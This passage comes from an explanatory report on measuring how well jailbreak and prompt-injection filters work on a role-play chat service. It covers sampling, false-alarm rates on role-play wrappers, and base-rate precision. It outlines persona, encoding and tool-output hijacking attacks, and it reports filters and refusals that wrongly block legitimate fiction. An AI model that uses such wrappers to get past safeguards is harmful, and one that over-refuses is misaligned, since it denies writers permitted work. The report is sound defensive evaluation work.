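Another way to estimate prevalence is to have people read a random sample of conversations, regardless of whether the filter flagged them. This doesn't require knowing the filter's error rates, but the sample must be large if attacks are rare. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 conversations has a 37% chance of containing no attacks. If reviewers find no attacks in *n* conversations, the upper limit on prevalence at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*, or 0.3% for 1,000 conversations.

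A sample of 10,000 would contain about 10 attacks. If reviewers found exactly 10, the 95% interval would run from roughly 5 to 18 per 10,000, or 500 to 1,800 attacks a day for the invented service. Reading the sample at two minutes per item would take more than 330 hours. A sample ten times as large, with 100 attacks found, would narrow the interval to about 810 to 1,220 attacks a day.

These intervals assume that the reviewers make no mistakes. At the 0.5% error rate used earlier, false attack labels would outnumber real attacks in the sample of 10,000 by about five to one. Having a second reviewer read every conversation that the first marks as an attack would add only about 60 readings.

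The interval also applies only to the period sampled. As the 211 Narotica users show, a small group can make thousands of attempts, so the daily total could change noticeably when one such group starts or stops. Spreading the same 10,000 readings over several weeks represents a typical day better than taking them all from one day.

Stratified sampling makes better use of the reviewers' time. The operator divides conversations into bands by filter score, reviews a larger share of the bands where attacks are likely, and then weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. If band *h* contains *N<sub>h</sub>* conversations, and reviewers find *a<sub>h</sub>* attacks among the *n<sub>h</sub>* they read, the estimated total number of attacks is the sum of *N<sub>h</sub>* × *a<sub>h</sub>* / *n<sub>h</sub>* over all bands.

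Suppose that 80 of the invented filter's 100 missed attacks score just below the threshold and the other 20 are scattered through the rest of the traffic. The operator could divide 10,000 readings like this:

| Score band, invented service | Conversations | Attacks | Reviewed | Attacks expected in sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,890 | 900 | 3,000 | 248 |
| Just below the threshold | 39,110 | 80 | 2,000 | 4 |
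| All other conversations | 950,000 | 20 | 5,000 | 0.1 |

Each attack found among the flagged conversations represents about 3.6 attacks in the full traffic, and each one found among those just below the threshold represents about 20. The estimated total has a standard error of about 86 attacks, compared with 316 for a simple random sample of the same size.

The estimate is weakest in the lowest band, where one attack in the sample would add 190 to the total. Reviewers would usually find none there, but by the 3/*n* rule, finding none in 5,000 is still compatible with as many as 570 attacks among the 950,000 conversations. If the filter has a serious blind spot, such as a style of attack that it scores as harmless, the attacks it misses will be in this band. An operator worried about blind spots should put more of its readings there than it would if it only wanted to minimize the standard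 error.

### Why unflagged conversations need checking

Teams that skip the lower bands and review only flags, as many will be tempted to do because the flags contain most of the attacks, make an error known in medicine as verification bias. If doctors biopsy only patients who screen positive, they never find the cancers that the screening missed, so the screening appears to catch every cancer.

For the invented service, reviewers who read every flag would find 900 attacks and have no evidence of the other 100. They would put prevalence at 0.09% instead of 0.1%, a small error, but they would have no way to estimate the detection rate. If attackers switched to a new kind of story and the filter's detection rate fell from 90% to 45%, the reviewers would find 450 attacks a day, and the number of attacks would seem to have halved.

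Reading some unflagged conversations solves the problem only if the operator weights them properly. Suppose reviewers read all 10,890 flagged conversations and 10,000 of the 989,110 unflagged ones. They would expect to find 900 attacks among the flagged conversations and one among the unflagged ones. Without weighting, the detection rate would be 900 out of 901, or 99.9%. But reviewers read only about one in 99 of the unflagged conversations, so the one missed attack represents about 99. The weighted detection rate is 900 out of 999, or 90%.

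That estimate depends heavily on a single conversation. If the sample had happened to include three missed attacks instead of one, the estimated detection rate would fall to 75%, and if it had included none, the estimate would be 100%. An operator should therefore report the detection rate with an uncertainty interval and keep adding to the sample of unflagged conversations.

Verification bias can also affect the published figures. To save work, *ToxicChat* ran an automated toxicity scorer over the first 7,599 prompts and treated the 4,668 with very low scores as non-toxic without human labeling. In a trial on 720 prompts, this rule missed only 1 of 48 toxic ones, but with so few toxic prompts the true miss rate could be as high as about 11%, and the trial didn't report jailbreaks separately. Jailbreaks may be the toxic prompts the rule is most likely to miss, since they often hide a request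 in harmless-looking text. At its recommended threshold, which was much higher than the sorting cutoff, the same scorer caught 2.7% of toxic prompts but only 1.2% of jailbreaks. If even 1% of the unlabeled prompts were jailbreaks, the jailbreak rate for the whole collection would be about 2.2% instead of 1.75%.

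## Measuring false alarms on legitimate role-play

A tester measures a filter's false-positive rate by running it on legitimate conversations and counting how many it flags. The result depends heavily on which conversations the tester picks. In tests by Waibl and colleagues, one small language model flagged 1.7% of ordinary harmless requests but 82% of harmless requests wrapped in the kind of scenario jailbreaks use.

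### Harmless requests in role-play wrappers

Those figures come from *BELLS-O*, the comparison of 33 filters described earlier. *BELLS-O* ran its jailbreak tests on 19 of them. Five were detectors built to spot jailbreaks or prompt injection (text that hijacks a model by posing as instructions, often from inside a document). The other 14 were general-purpose models, asked to answer 1 if a prompt was harmful and 0 if it wasn't.

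For the main jailbreak set, Waibl and colleagues took 620 harmful and 100 harmless requests and disguised each in nine ways. Eight were single techniques, such as encoding the text or translating it into a rarely used language. The ninth was a pool of five psychological techniques: persona and role-play, appeals to authority, hypothetical framing (such as a screenplay), nested scenes, and tricks that exploit human weaknesses a model may have learned from its training data. For this pool, an uncensored language model invented a scenario in which the request would seem plausible, and the scenario was then merged with the request. These techniques overlap, since the published example of an appeal to authority also gives the model a role, as a control system for a city's power grid.

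Because the benchmark labels prompts by intent, any flag on one of the 100 harmless requests is a false alarm. In the psychological pool, the median false-positive rate was 70% for the dedicated detectors and 16.8% for the general-purpose models. The table shows all five dedicated detectors and a selection of the general-purpose models. Its last column is the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate, which is the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds that a prompt is an attack.

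| Filter, psychological wrappers | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard (dedicated) | 99.2% | 94.0% | 1.1 |
| PIGuard (dedicated) | 91.3% | 94.0% | 1.0 |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M (dedicated) | 70.5% | 70.0% | 1.0 |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M (dedicated) | 68.9% | 62.0% | 1.1 |
| LLM Guard (dedicated) | 51.9% | 63.0% | 0.8 |
| Ministral 3B | 92.3% | 82.0% | 1.1 |
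| GPT-5.2 | 95.0% | 19.0% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.4% | 12.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.4% | 7.0% | 13.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.4% | 9.6% | 7.0 |

Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M flagged harmful and harmless requests at almost the same rate. Its ratio was therefore close to 1, which means that in this pool a flag gave the operator almost no information about whether a request was harmful. The classifier also did not do well as a detector of attempts to override instructions, which Meta could say is its purpose. A good detector would have flagged nearly every prompt with such a wrapper, whether or not the request was harmful, but this one let about 30% of the pool through.

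Among the general-purpose models, newer or larger versions mostly raised fewer false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 30.4% of the harmless requests in this pool, and Sonnet 4.6 flagged 9.6%. Ministral's rate fell from 82% for the 3B model to 21% for the 14B model. Detection rates also fell, from 72.3% to 67.4% for Sonnet and from 92.3% to 69.8% for Ministral, so part of the improvement came from flagging fewer requests overall.

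When an operator uses a commercial model as a judge, the provider's own filters may also affect the results. Anthropic runs safety classifiers that can stop Claude from answering, and Waibl and colleagues counted each stop as a flag. Sonnet 4.6 had a false-positive rate of 14.4% across all the jailbreak tests with harmless prompts, but the rate would have been 3.5% without those stops.

False alarms were far rarer on ordinary requests. In the benchmark's content moderation test, 24 filters flagged an average of 1.4% of 300 plainly harmless prompts. Without Lakera Guard, which flagged 20.3%, the average is about 0.5%. Comparing the 1.4% average with the 70% would be misleading, because Lakera Guard was the only dedicated detector in both tests. It is fairer to compare each filter's own results across the two tests. The false alarm rate rose from 0.3% on the plain prompts to 19% on the wrapped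 ones for GPT-5.2, from 0% to 9.6% for Sonnet 4.6, and from 20.3% to 94% for Lakera Guard. The 100 wrapped requests came from the same set of 300, so the wrapper is the most likely cause of the increase.

### What the wrapper tests leave uncertain

With only 100 harmless prompts in the pool, a measured false-alarm rate of 70% is compatible with a true rate from 60% to 78%. The benchmark doesn't give separate results for the five techniques. If each had an equal share, only about 20 of the harmless prompts used persona or role-play, and a filter that flagged 14 of those 20 could have a true rate from 48% to 85%.

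The gap between the two kinds of filter also varies with the wrappers. The medians given earlier for jailbreak-shaped prompts, 50.4% and 14.2%, combine three datasets, and in one of them all 836 harmless prompts wrap the same sentence. On the 210 harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection, the median false-alarm rate was 31.0% for dedicated detectors and 15.7% for general-purpose models. The ratio was about two to one, compared with about four to one in the psychological pool.

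A bigger limitation is that a language model wrote the scenarios to make forbidden requests look acceptable, and the harmless requests inside them are everyday questions. Role-play that people write for pleasure seldom tells the model to drop its rules, so dedicated detectors would probably flag less than 70% of it. But it is often much longer and darker than anything in the benchmark, which tests single messages and leaves out borderline content. Waibl and colleagues expect borderline prompts to raise the false-positive rates of both kinds of filter. So the 16.8% figure for a general-purpose judge could be too high or too low for real role-play.

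### Why filters react to wording

A classifier trained on attacks and ordinary prompts can score well by learning which words are common in attacks. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduces a test for this reliance on word frequency, which it calls over-defence. The test covers prompt injection, so it applies to persona jailbreaks only by analogy.

NotInject is a test set of 339 harmless sentences that contain words typical of attacks. The candidates were words that ranked much higher by frequency in a set of attacks than in a set of harmless prompts. A language model and three people with security expertise removed irrelevant words, and GPT-4o-mini then wrote sentences containing one, two or three of the rest.

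The first version of Meta's Prompt Guard flagged all but three of the 339 benign sentences. ProtectAI's detector, the best open-source one tested, flagged 43%. When Li and Liu gave that detector a question about whether to ignore a warning in some code, it put most of its weight on the word "ignore" and classified the question as an attack. Llama Guard 3 flagged only one of the sentences, but it also caught only 28% of real injections, so it may just flag very little.

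Training a classifier on more attacks can increase false alarms. Li and Liu added injections in unusual formats, such as spreadsheets and log files, to the training data of their own classifier. Its detection rate rose from 70.2% to 76.0%, but its false-positive rate on NotInject also rose, from 24.8% to 35.7%. They then ran the classifier on every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token it flagged revealed a bias. They generated 1,000 harmless sentences using the flagged tokens, added them to the training data and retrained the classifier from scratch. The false-positive rate fell to 12.7%, and the detection rate rose slightly to 77.4%.

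Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) published the method under a new name in *PIGuard*, and PIGuard is one of the five dedicated detectors in *BELLS-O*. There, it caught 92.1% of prompt injection attacks with a false-positive rate of 0.3%, but it flagged 94% of the harmless requests in psychological wrappers. This is probably because the repair works on single words, whereas a role-play wrapper can resemble an attack without containing any suspicious word.

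Newer filters make fewer mistakes on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several models built to detect harmful content in general. Granite flagged 1.8% of the sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three, while Qwen3Guard flagged 0% and 3.5%. ShieldGemma and a new model, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none, but ShieldGemma's 2B version caught only 18.3% of plainly harmful requests in tests by Waibl and colleagues.

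A more ambitious remedy is to separate what a prompt asks for from how it asks. Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, call these the goal and the framing. In their account, a model complies with a request when

*ω*(framing) · (*r* − *b*) > *U*

where *r* is the reward for doing the task, *b* is the penalty, *U* is a learned threshold and *ω* is the set of weights given to the different considerations. The goal fixes the reward and the penalty. A story leaves both unchanged but alters the weights, which can turn a refusal into compliance.

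Farzam and colleagues trained a small network to separate a prompt's goal from its framing. They built a set of 6,269 prompts by having GPT-4.1 rewrite prompts so that some pairs shared a goal in different framings and others shared a framing with different goals. The network converts a model's activations into two lists of numbers, one for the goal and one for the framing. The separation is only partial. With Llama 3 8B, differences in goal explained 37% of the variation in the goal numbers, but also 18% of the variation in the framing numbers.

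Their filter, FrameShield, uses only the framing. It compares a prompt's framing with that of about 1,200 harmless prompts and flags the prompt if its framing is unusual enough. The better of its two versions was right on 74% to 94% of prompts, depending on the model. Because it ignores the goal, it generalises well to new harmful goals, but it suits a role-play service badly, since a novelist and an attacker who use the same framing would get the same score. The threshold is set so that about 5% of harmless prompts like the 1,200 would exceed it. At that rate, the invented service would have 4,950 false alarms a day among its 99,000 legitimate role-play conversations. An operator that defines attacks by intent would have more use for the goal numbers, if a later version could separate them more cleanly.

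### What over-refusal benchmarks cover

Over-refusal means refusing a legitimate request, or giving it a worse answer, because it resembles a harmful one. Most benchmarks for it were built to test chatbots, but an operator can run the same prompts through a filter and count how many it flags.

The best-known benchmark, *XSTest* by Röttger and colleagues (2024), has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. One of its ten types of safe prompt, with 25 examples, asks for private details about fictional characters but doesn't ask the model to play anyone. *OR-Bench*, by Cui and colleagues (2024), has 80,000 prompts written by language models, and *FalseReject*, by Zhang and colleagues (2025), has about 16,000. Both sort their prompts by the kind of harm they seem to involve, such as violence or deception, so a good overall score on either doesn't show how a filter treats stories and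 games.

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to filters in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*. They paired 417 harmful prompts with 417 harmless ones on the same topics, without jailbreak wrappers. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 5% of the harmless prompts, Llama Guard flagged 6%, the reasoning model o3 flagged 14%, and the first Prompt Guard flagged all of them. InjecGuard flagged only 6%, but it caught less than half of the harmful prompts.

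One of the false alarms was a request for a poem about the Holocaust and the Nazi party. The harmful prompt paired with it asked for a poem glorifying them. Physical harm was the most common topic among the false alarms, followed by privacy and sexual content. Fiction often involves violence and sex, so writers would probably get a disproportionate share of these errors. Some of the labels are debatable. The prompts labeled harmless include a request for instructions for remotely accessing a cash machine, which many reviewers would want flagged.

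### The spectrum effect

A medical test's specificity depends on which people without the disease take it, a dependence called the spectrum effect. The usual blood test for prostate cancer measures a protein whose level also rises when the prostate is enlarged but free of cancer. Researchers who tried the test on healthy young men would see very few false positives. A clinic whose patients are mostly older men with enlarged prostates would see many more at the same cut-off.

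Low prevalence reduces precision without changing the false-positive rate, but the spectrum effect changes the rate itself, because some legitimate conversations look more like attacks than others. The *f* in the precision formula therefore describes a filter together with a particular mix of legitimate traffic. For a service with two kinds of traffic,

*f* = *w*<sub>o</sub>*f*<sub>o</sub> + *w*<sub>r</sub>*f*<sub>r</sub>

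where *w*<sub>o</sub> and *w*<sub>r</sub> are the shares of legitimate conversations that are ordinary and role-play, and *f*<sub>o</sub> and *f*<sub>r</sub> are the false-positive rates for each.

The hypothetical filter wrongly flags 1% of all legitimate conversations, or 9,990 a day. If its rate on the 900,000 ordinary conversations is 0.3%, they account for 2,700 of these false alarms. The other 7,290 come from the 99,000 legitimate role-play conversations, a rate of 7.4%. A vendor that tested the filter only on ordinary prompts could truthfully advertise a false alarm rate of 0.3%. If the developer of a companion app bought the filter on that basis, and 90% of the app's legitimate conversations were role-play, the filter would wrongly flag 6.7% of the app's legitimate conversations.

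### How many legitimate conversations to test

Six of the 24 filters in the content moderation test flagged none of the 300 harmless prompts. Their false-positive rates could still be 1%, because a filter with that rate would flag none of the 300 prompts about one time in twenty.

If a filter's true rate is *f* and the test prompts are independent, the probability of no false alarms in *n* prompts is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this probability 5%:

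(1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *f*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *f*, ln(1 − *f*) is close to −*f*, so

*f* ≈ 3/*n*

The rule of three, used earlier for prevalence, also gives an upper limit on the false alarm rate. With 300 prompts and no false alarms, the limit is 1%. Waibl and colleagues give 1.3% for the same result because they use a two-sided interval, which is more cautious. A limit of 0.1% requires 3,000 prompts without a false alarm, and 0.01% requires 30,000.

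A single false alarm raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to about 6.3/*n*. An operator that wants to show a rate below 0.1% and expects an occasional false alarm should therefore plan for 5,000 to 6,000 prompts.

These limits hold only if the filter's errors are independent from prompt to prompt, and errors on messages from the same story usually aren't. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by a design effect. One dataset in *BELLS-O* builds 8,233 attacks from ten harmful requests. Waibl and colleagues put its design effect at about 53, so those attacks provide roughly as much information as 155 independent ones.

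If each user contributes *m* conversations and the results for one user's conversations have correlation ρ, the design effect is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With ten conversations per user and a correlation of 0.5, it is 5.5. A sample of 3,000 conversations would then be equivalent to about 545 independent ones, and finding no false alarms would give an upper bound of 0.55% on the false alarm rate, instead of the 0.1% that 3,000 independent conversations would give.

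### A test set in three parts

A useful test set has three parts, and the operator should report a false-positive rate for each. The sizes below suit the invented service.

| Part | Source | Use | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | Random sample of the service's conversations without role-play | Predicting how many false alarms most users will cause | 30,000 |
| Real role-play | Random sample of role-play and fiction, one conversation per user | Finding how often the filter interrupts writers and players | 3,000 |
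| Lookalike prompts | Legitimate prompts chosen or written to resemble attacks, each with a harmful twin | Comparing filters and finding weaknesses | A few hundred pairs |

Ordinary traffic needs the largest sample because its false-alarm rate is low and its volume is high. At a true rate of 0.3%, a sample of 3,000 conversations would produce about nine false alarms, and the estimate for the whole service could range from 1,200 to 5,100 a day. With a sample of 30,000, the range narrows to about 2,200 to 3,300. For role-play, with a hypothetical rate of 7.4%, a sample of 3,000 is enough to place the rate between about 6.4% and 8.3%.

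The role-play sample should contain whole conversations, because the filter may behave differently at the hundredth message than at the first. Taking one conversation per user keeps the sampled conversations independent, but it counts a daily user the same as someone who tried role-play once. To predict the daily number of false alarms, the operator should weight each user's result by how many conversations that user has.

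A random sample of real role-play will also include some attacks. In the invented service, 1% of role-play conversations are attacks, so a sample of 3,000 would contain about 30. If the filter caught 27 of them and the operator counted those as false alarms, they would add 0.9 percentage points to the measured rate. To prevent this, reviewers can read only the flagged conversations, about 250 of the 3,000, and remove the real attacks. This works well enough here because the three missed attacks left in the sample barely change the number of legitimate conversations. Mixing in some unflagged conversations helps keep reviewers from assuming that everything they see is suspicious.

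The test set should include the legitimate prompts most likely to be mistaken for jailbreaks, such as a fictional murderer's confession, a tyrant in a game who never breaks character, a companion told not to mention being an AI, and a harmless question pasted into a known jailbreak. Each should be paired with a harmful prompt that has the same character and setting but includes a request for something dangerous. If a filter flags the harmless and harmful versions equally often, as Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M nearly did, it is reacting to the story rather than the request.

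People should write at least some of these pairs. In an early run of *BELLS-O*, a small Mistral model caught 97% of the harmful prompts, suspiciously more than any rival. Another Mistral model had generated many of those prompts. After Waibl and colleagues had a different model paraphrase the generated prompts, the score fell to 94%. An operator that uses one company's model as a judge should avoid using the same company's models to write the test.

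The operator estimates the overall false-positive rate by averaging the rates for ordinary traffic and real role-play, weighted by their shares of legitimate conversations. This average should exclude the rate for lookalike prompts, because the sample of real role-play already contains lookalikes in the proportion that users write them.

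## Working out how many flags will be right

An operator with estimates of prevalence, the detection rate and the false-positive rate can predict a filter's precision before switching it on. It can also work backwards from the precision it wants to the highest false-positive rate that would allow it. A computer security researcher did this in 1999 for alarms on an office network, and found that the false-positive rate had to be extremely low.

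### Axelsson's argument about intrusion alarms

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network with a couple of dozen users. Its computers write about 1,000,000 audit records (log entries) a day. Two attempted intrusions a day affect about ten records each, so about 20 records in a million come from intrusions, a prevalence of 0.002%. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions, so the prevalence is the same.

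Suppose a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 100,000. It produces two true alarms and about one false alarm a day, so its precision, the share of alarms that are right, is two-thirds. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, which Axelsson thought more realistic, precision falls to 58%. The false-positive rate matters far more. If that rate is 0.1%, there are 100 false alarms a day and at most two true ones, so precision is about 2%.

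In the rest of the argument, Axelsson assumed a single security officer with other duties, who might have time to check 100 alarms a day but would soon stop checking them if 98 were false. An expanded version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), says that nobody had tested this on intrusion alarms. It relies on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most people stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms are false.

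Axelsson concluded that a useful detector needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 events. The 2000 version compares this target with published test results. Some detectors that looked for known attack patterns came close, but most of those that looked for unusual behaviour had rates at least ten times too high. Axelsson said that nobody had yet shown that detectors could meet the target in real use, but did not claim that it was impossible.

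### What carries over to chat traffic

Attacks on chat services are also rare, but probably not as rare as in Axelsson's network. The invented service's prevalence of 0.1% is 50 times as high, so its filter can have a false-positive rate about 50 times as high and still reach the same precision. The greater importance of the false-positive rate also carries over, because it follows from the arithmetic.

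The example of the security officer applies only if people read the flags. If a flag triggers an automatic refusal, nobody loses faith in the filter, and it can go on refusing users' legitimate requests indefinitely. If people do read the flags, the number of flags may be a bigger problem than the filter's precision. On the invented service, a filter that caught 900 attacks a day with 50% precision would raise 1,800 flags a day, which would take 60 hours to read at two minutes each.

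Axelsson expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would write more records without attracting more intruders. This seems less likely for chat services, which grow largely by adding users. Some of the new users will be attackers, so the prevalence of attacks need not fall as traffic rises.

The assumption that all harmless events are equally likely to set off an alarm fits chat worst, because legitimate role-play tends to set one off far more often than ordinary questions do.

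### The highest false-positive rate an operator can accept

The calculation is easiest with the rearranged precision formula given earlier, written in odds (the number of attacks for each legitimate conversation):

odds after a flag = odds before × *d* / *f*

Statisticians call *d*/*f* the likelihood ratio. For the invented filter it is 90.

To find the highest false-positive rate that gives a wanted precision *p*, write the odds after a flag as *p*/(1 − *p*) and solve for *f*:

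*f* = *d* × π/(1 − π) × (1 − *p*)/*p*

For a precision of 50%, the last factor is 1. With a detection rate of 90% and a prevalence of 0.1%, *f* is 0.9/999, or about 0.09%. The filter can then raise one false alarm for every 1,110 legitimate conversations, and its likelihood ratio has to be 999. The table gives the limit for other targets, using the prevalence range suggested earlier as a starting point for persona attacks.

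| Precision wanted (detection rate 90%) | Prevalence 1% | Prevalence 0.1% | Prevalence 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.2% | 0.81% | 0.081% |
| 25% | 2.7% | 0.27% | 0.027% |
| 50% | 0.91% | 0.09% | 0.009% |
| 90% | 0.10% | 0.01% | 0.001% |

An operator that doesn't know its prevalence to within a factor of ten can't know its precision well. If it sets the false-positive rate at 0.09%, aiming for 50% precision, it will get about 9% when the true prevalence is 0.01% and about 91% when it is 1%. Changes in the false-positive rate have a similar effect. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) gives an example about deepfake fraud with the same rates as the invented service. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% raises precision from 8.3% to 47.4%, and making attacks ten times as common instead raises it to 47.6%.

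Raising the detection rate helps much less. Even a filter that caught every attack would need a false-positive rate of 0.1%, instead of 0.09%, for half of its flags to be right. Accepting a lower detection rate can sometimes increase the share of flags that are right. If a stricter threshold caught only 50% of attacks but cut the false-positive rate to 0.05%, the likelihood ratio would be 1,000 and half of the flags would be right.

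Converting a filter's scores into better-calibrated probabilities doesn't increase the share of flags that are right. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, proves this for tools that predict which defendants will be arrested for a violent crime while awaiting trial. Recalibration changes the scores but not their order, so at the matching threshold the tool flags the same people. The problem is milder for these tools than for jailbreak filters, but if 3% of defendants are rearrested, the likelihood ratio must still be at least 32 for half of the high-risk labels to be right. Pollanen estimates that current tools reach between 2 and 6.

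Published false-positive rates suggest that few jailbreak filters meet the 0.09% limit. On a set of harmless prompts, *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports rates of 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, 0.6% for PromptGuard, 1.6% for its own system and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation service. Even if each filter caught every attack, their precision at a prevalence of 0.1% would be about 50%, 14%, 6% and 4%, respectively. Llama Guard 4 comes close to the limit, but it would need to keep its false-positive rate that low on an operator's own traffic, including the kind of role-play that often caused false alarms in the wrapper tests described earlier.

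### What happens when tests use realistic base rates

Two studies from 2026 work out precision at several levels of prevalence. Neither is about persona jailbreaks, so they serve only as analogies.

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested detectors of prompt injection. The best one did extremely well on a usual measure, AUROC, the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt. Its AUROC was 0.998. If one prompt in ten were an attack, 89.3% of its flags would be right. At one in 100 the figure falls to 43.1%, and at one in 1,000 to 7.0%. The detector has the same likelihood ratio in all three cases, meaning it is always about 75 times as likely to flag an attack as a harmless prompt. For a second detector, with a ratio of about 39, the share of correct flags falls from 81.3% at one in ten to 3.8% at one in 1,000.

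Even 7.0% precision may be optimistic, because it assumes that harmless traffic looks like the ordinary prompts in the test set. The detector flagged about 1.2% of those, but it flagged 38% of 1,472 harmless prompts that discussed security or resembled injections. If one harmless prompt in twenty were like these, the overall false-positive rate would be about 3.1%, and with one attack in 1,000 prompts, precision would be about 3%.

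A stricter threshold would not remove many of these false alarms. In one training run, the detector scored about a third of the lookalike prompts at 0.9 or more, as high as real attacks. Shire and Kim tried the full range of thresholds on each of the three detectors they had trained. No threshold brought the false-positive rate down to 10% on lookalikes from public collections while the detector still did well on the main test.

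Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied AI agents, models that act through tools such as email. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in the text that a tool returns. In eleven earlier evaluations of detectors for this, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test items, and none varied that share. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues trained had an AUROC of 0.879. With 2% of sessions hijacked, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every correct flag. With 0.1% hijacked, its precision would be 0.4%.

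Precision also depended on which harmless sessions were in the test. The detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary sessions but 38.7% of lookalikes, which were designed to resemble attacks. With 2% of sessions hijacked, its precision was 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were lookalikes. Abbasi and colleagues conclude that this mix matters as much as prevalence. In their test, replacing one kind of harmless session with the other had about the same effect as moving prevalence between 1% and 3%. For persona attacks, prevalence could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01% to 1%, so not knowing it is probably the larger source of error. But an operator can measure its mix of legitimate traffic fairly easily, which makes errors about the mix easier to avoid.

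### Why AUROC hides the problem

AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The detection rate depends only on the attacks and the false-positive rate only on the legitimate items, so the curve is the same whether attacks make up half the traffic or a thousandth of it. The area also includes thresholds that no operator would use. A service that can tolerate a false-positive rate of at most 0.1% can use only the leftmost thousandth of the curve.

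McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, give a formula that makes this easier to see. Set the threshold at the score of each attack in turn, note the false-positive rate each time, and take the average. AUROC is one minus that average. Two imaginary filters for the invented service show how misleading the result can be:

- Filter A gives 1% of legitimate conversations a higher score than any attack, and gives the rest a lower score than any attack. The false-positive rate is 1% at every attack's score, so its AUROC is 0.99. It can't catch a single attack without also flagging 9,990 legitimate conversations, and its precision is never higher than 9.1%.
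- Filter B gives 90% of attacks a higher score than any legitimate conversation, and scores the other 10% at random. Its AUROC is only 0.95, but it can catch 900 attacks a day without a single false alarm.

An operator that chose by AUROC would pick filter A. Real filters with similar AUROCs can also differ widely in precision. Abbasi and colleagues ran a monitor released by Meta on recorded agent sessions, using two different language models to make the judgements. The AUROC was 0.930 with the first model and 0.934 with the second. But with 2% of sessions hijacked, precision was 9.6% with the first and 32.0% with the second, mainly because the first flagged 17.3% of harmless sessions and the second 3.8%.

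A precision-recall curve plots precision against the detection rate (also called recall). Each point corresponds to a point on the ROC curve, but its height also depends on prevalence. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) illustrate this in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* with 20 items and a classifier that catches 60% of positives and wrongly flags 40% of negatives. With ten positives and ten negatives, its precision is 60%. With five positives and fifteen negatives, precision falls to 33%, although accuracy is still 60%. A classifier that guesses at random always has an AUROC of 0.5, but its precision equals the prevalence, which would be 0.1% on the invented service.

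A precision-recall curve depends on the prevalence of attacks in the test set. If half the prompts in a vendor's test set are attacks, the curve will look excellent but be of little use for predicting precision on the operator's own service. The operator can instead take the measured detection and false-positive rates at each threshold and recalculate precision at its own prevalence. Abbasi and colleagues did this for the detector with an AUROC of 0.879. The area under its precision-recall curve was 0.523 with 10% of sessions hijacked, 0.232 with 2%, and 0.156 with 1%.

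McDermott and colleagues warn against treating the area under the precision-recall curve as the better measure whenever attacks are rare. It gives extra weight to mistakes among the highest-scoring items, which suits an operator that mainly wants to avoid false alarms but not one more worried about missed attacks. It can also favour groups in which positives are more common. In a simulation with two groups, where 5% of one and 1% of the other were positive, repeatedly choosing changes that increased the area improved the ranking within the first group and sometimes worsened it within the second. If persona attacks were more common in crime stories than in companion chats, a team that chose filters by this measure might serve crime writers better at the expense of companion chat users.

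An operator that knows roughly what false-positive rate it can tolerate can use the share of attacks the filter catches at that rate instead of either area. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting this share separately for each family of jailbreak. The false-positive rate has to be low enough, though. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen prompt-injection detectors at a rate of 1%, which is stricter than many tests but still about ten times too high for half of the flags to be right at a prevalence of 0.1%.

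### When most false alarms fall on role-players

Suppose that a different filter on the invented service still catches 90% of attacks, but flags 10% of legitimate role-play and 0.1% of everything else:

| Invented service, one day | Conversations | Caught attacks | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play and fiction | 100,000 | 900 | 9,900 | 8.3% |
| Everything else | 900,000 | 0 | 900 | 0% |
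| Total | 1,000,000 | 900 | 10,800 | 7.7% |

The overall false-positive rate is 1.08%. Both this rate and the precision are close to those of the first invented filter. But 92% of the false alarms fall on role-players, who have only about 10% of the legitimate conversations. A legitimate role-play is 100 times as likely to set off the filter as any other legitimate conversation.

Screening only role-play would barely improve precision in the invented service, raising it from 7.7% to 8.3%. Ho and colleagues suggest something similar for fraud, where checking only high-value transactions could raise the share of attacks among the items screened. Screening only role-play would raise prevalence from 0.1% to 1%, and if the false-positive rate stayed at 1.08%, precision would rise to 46%. But the false-positive rate within role-play is 10%, so the likelihood ratio falls from 83 to 9, which almost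 cancels out the roughly tenfold rise in prevalence.

Screening only role-play would still avoid needlessly interrupting 900 people a day. In the invented service, it would miss no attacks if the operator could identify role-play perfectly, but in practice it would miss some. The fiction classifier described earlier found 94% of fiction. If a similar one missed 6% of the 900 attacks that the filter would have caught, about 54 more would get through.

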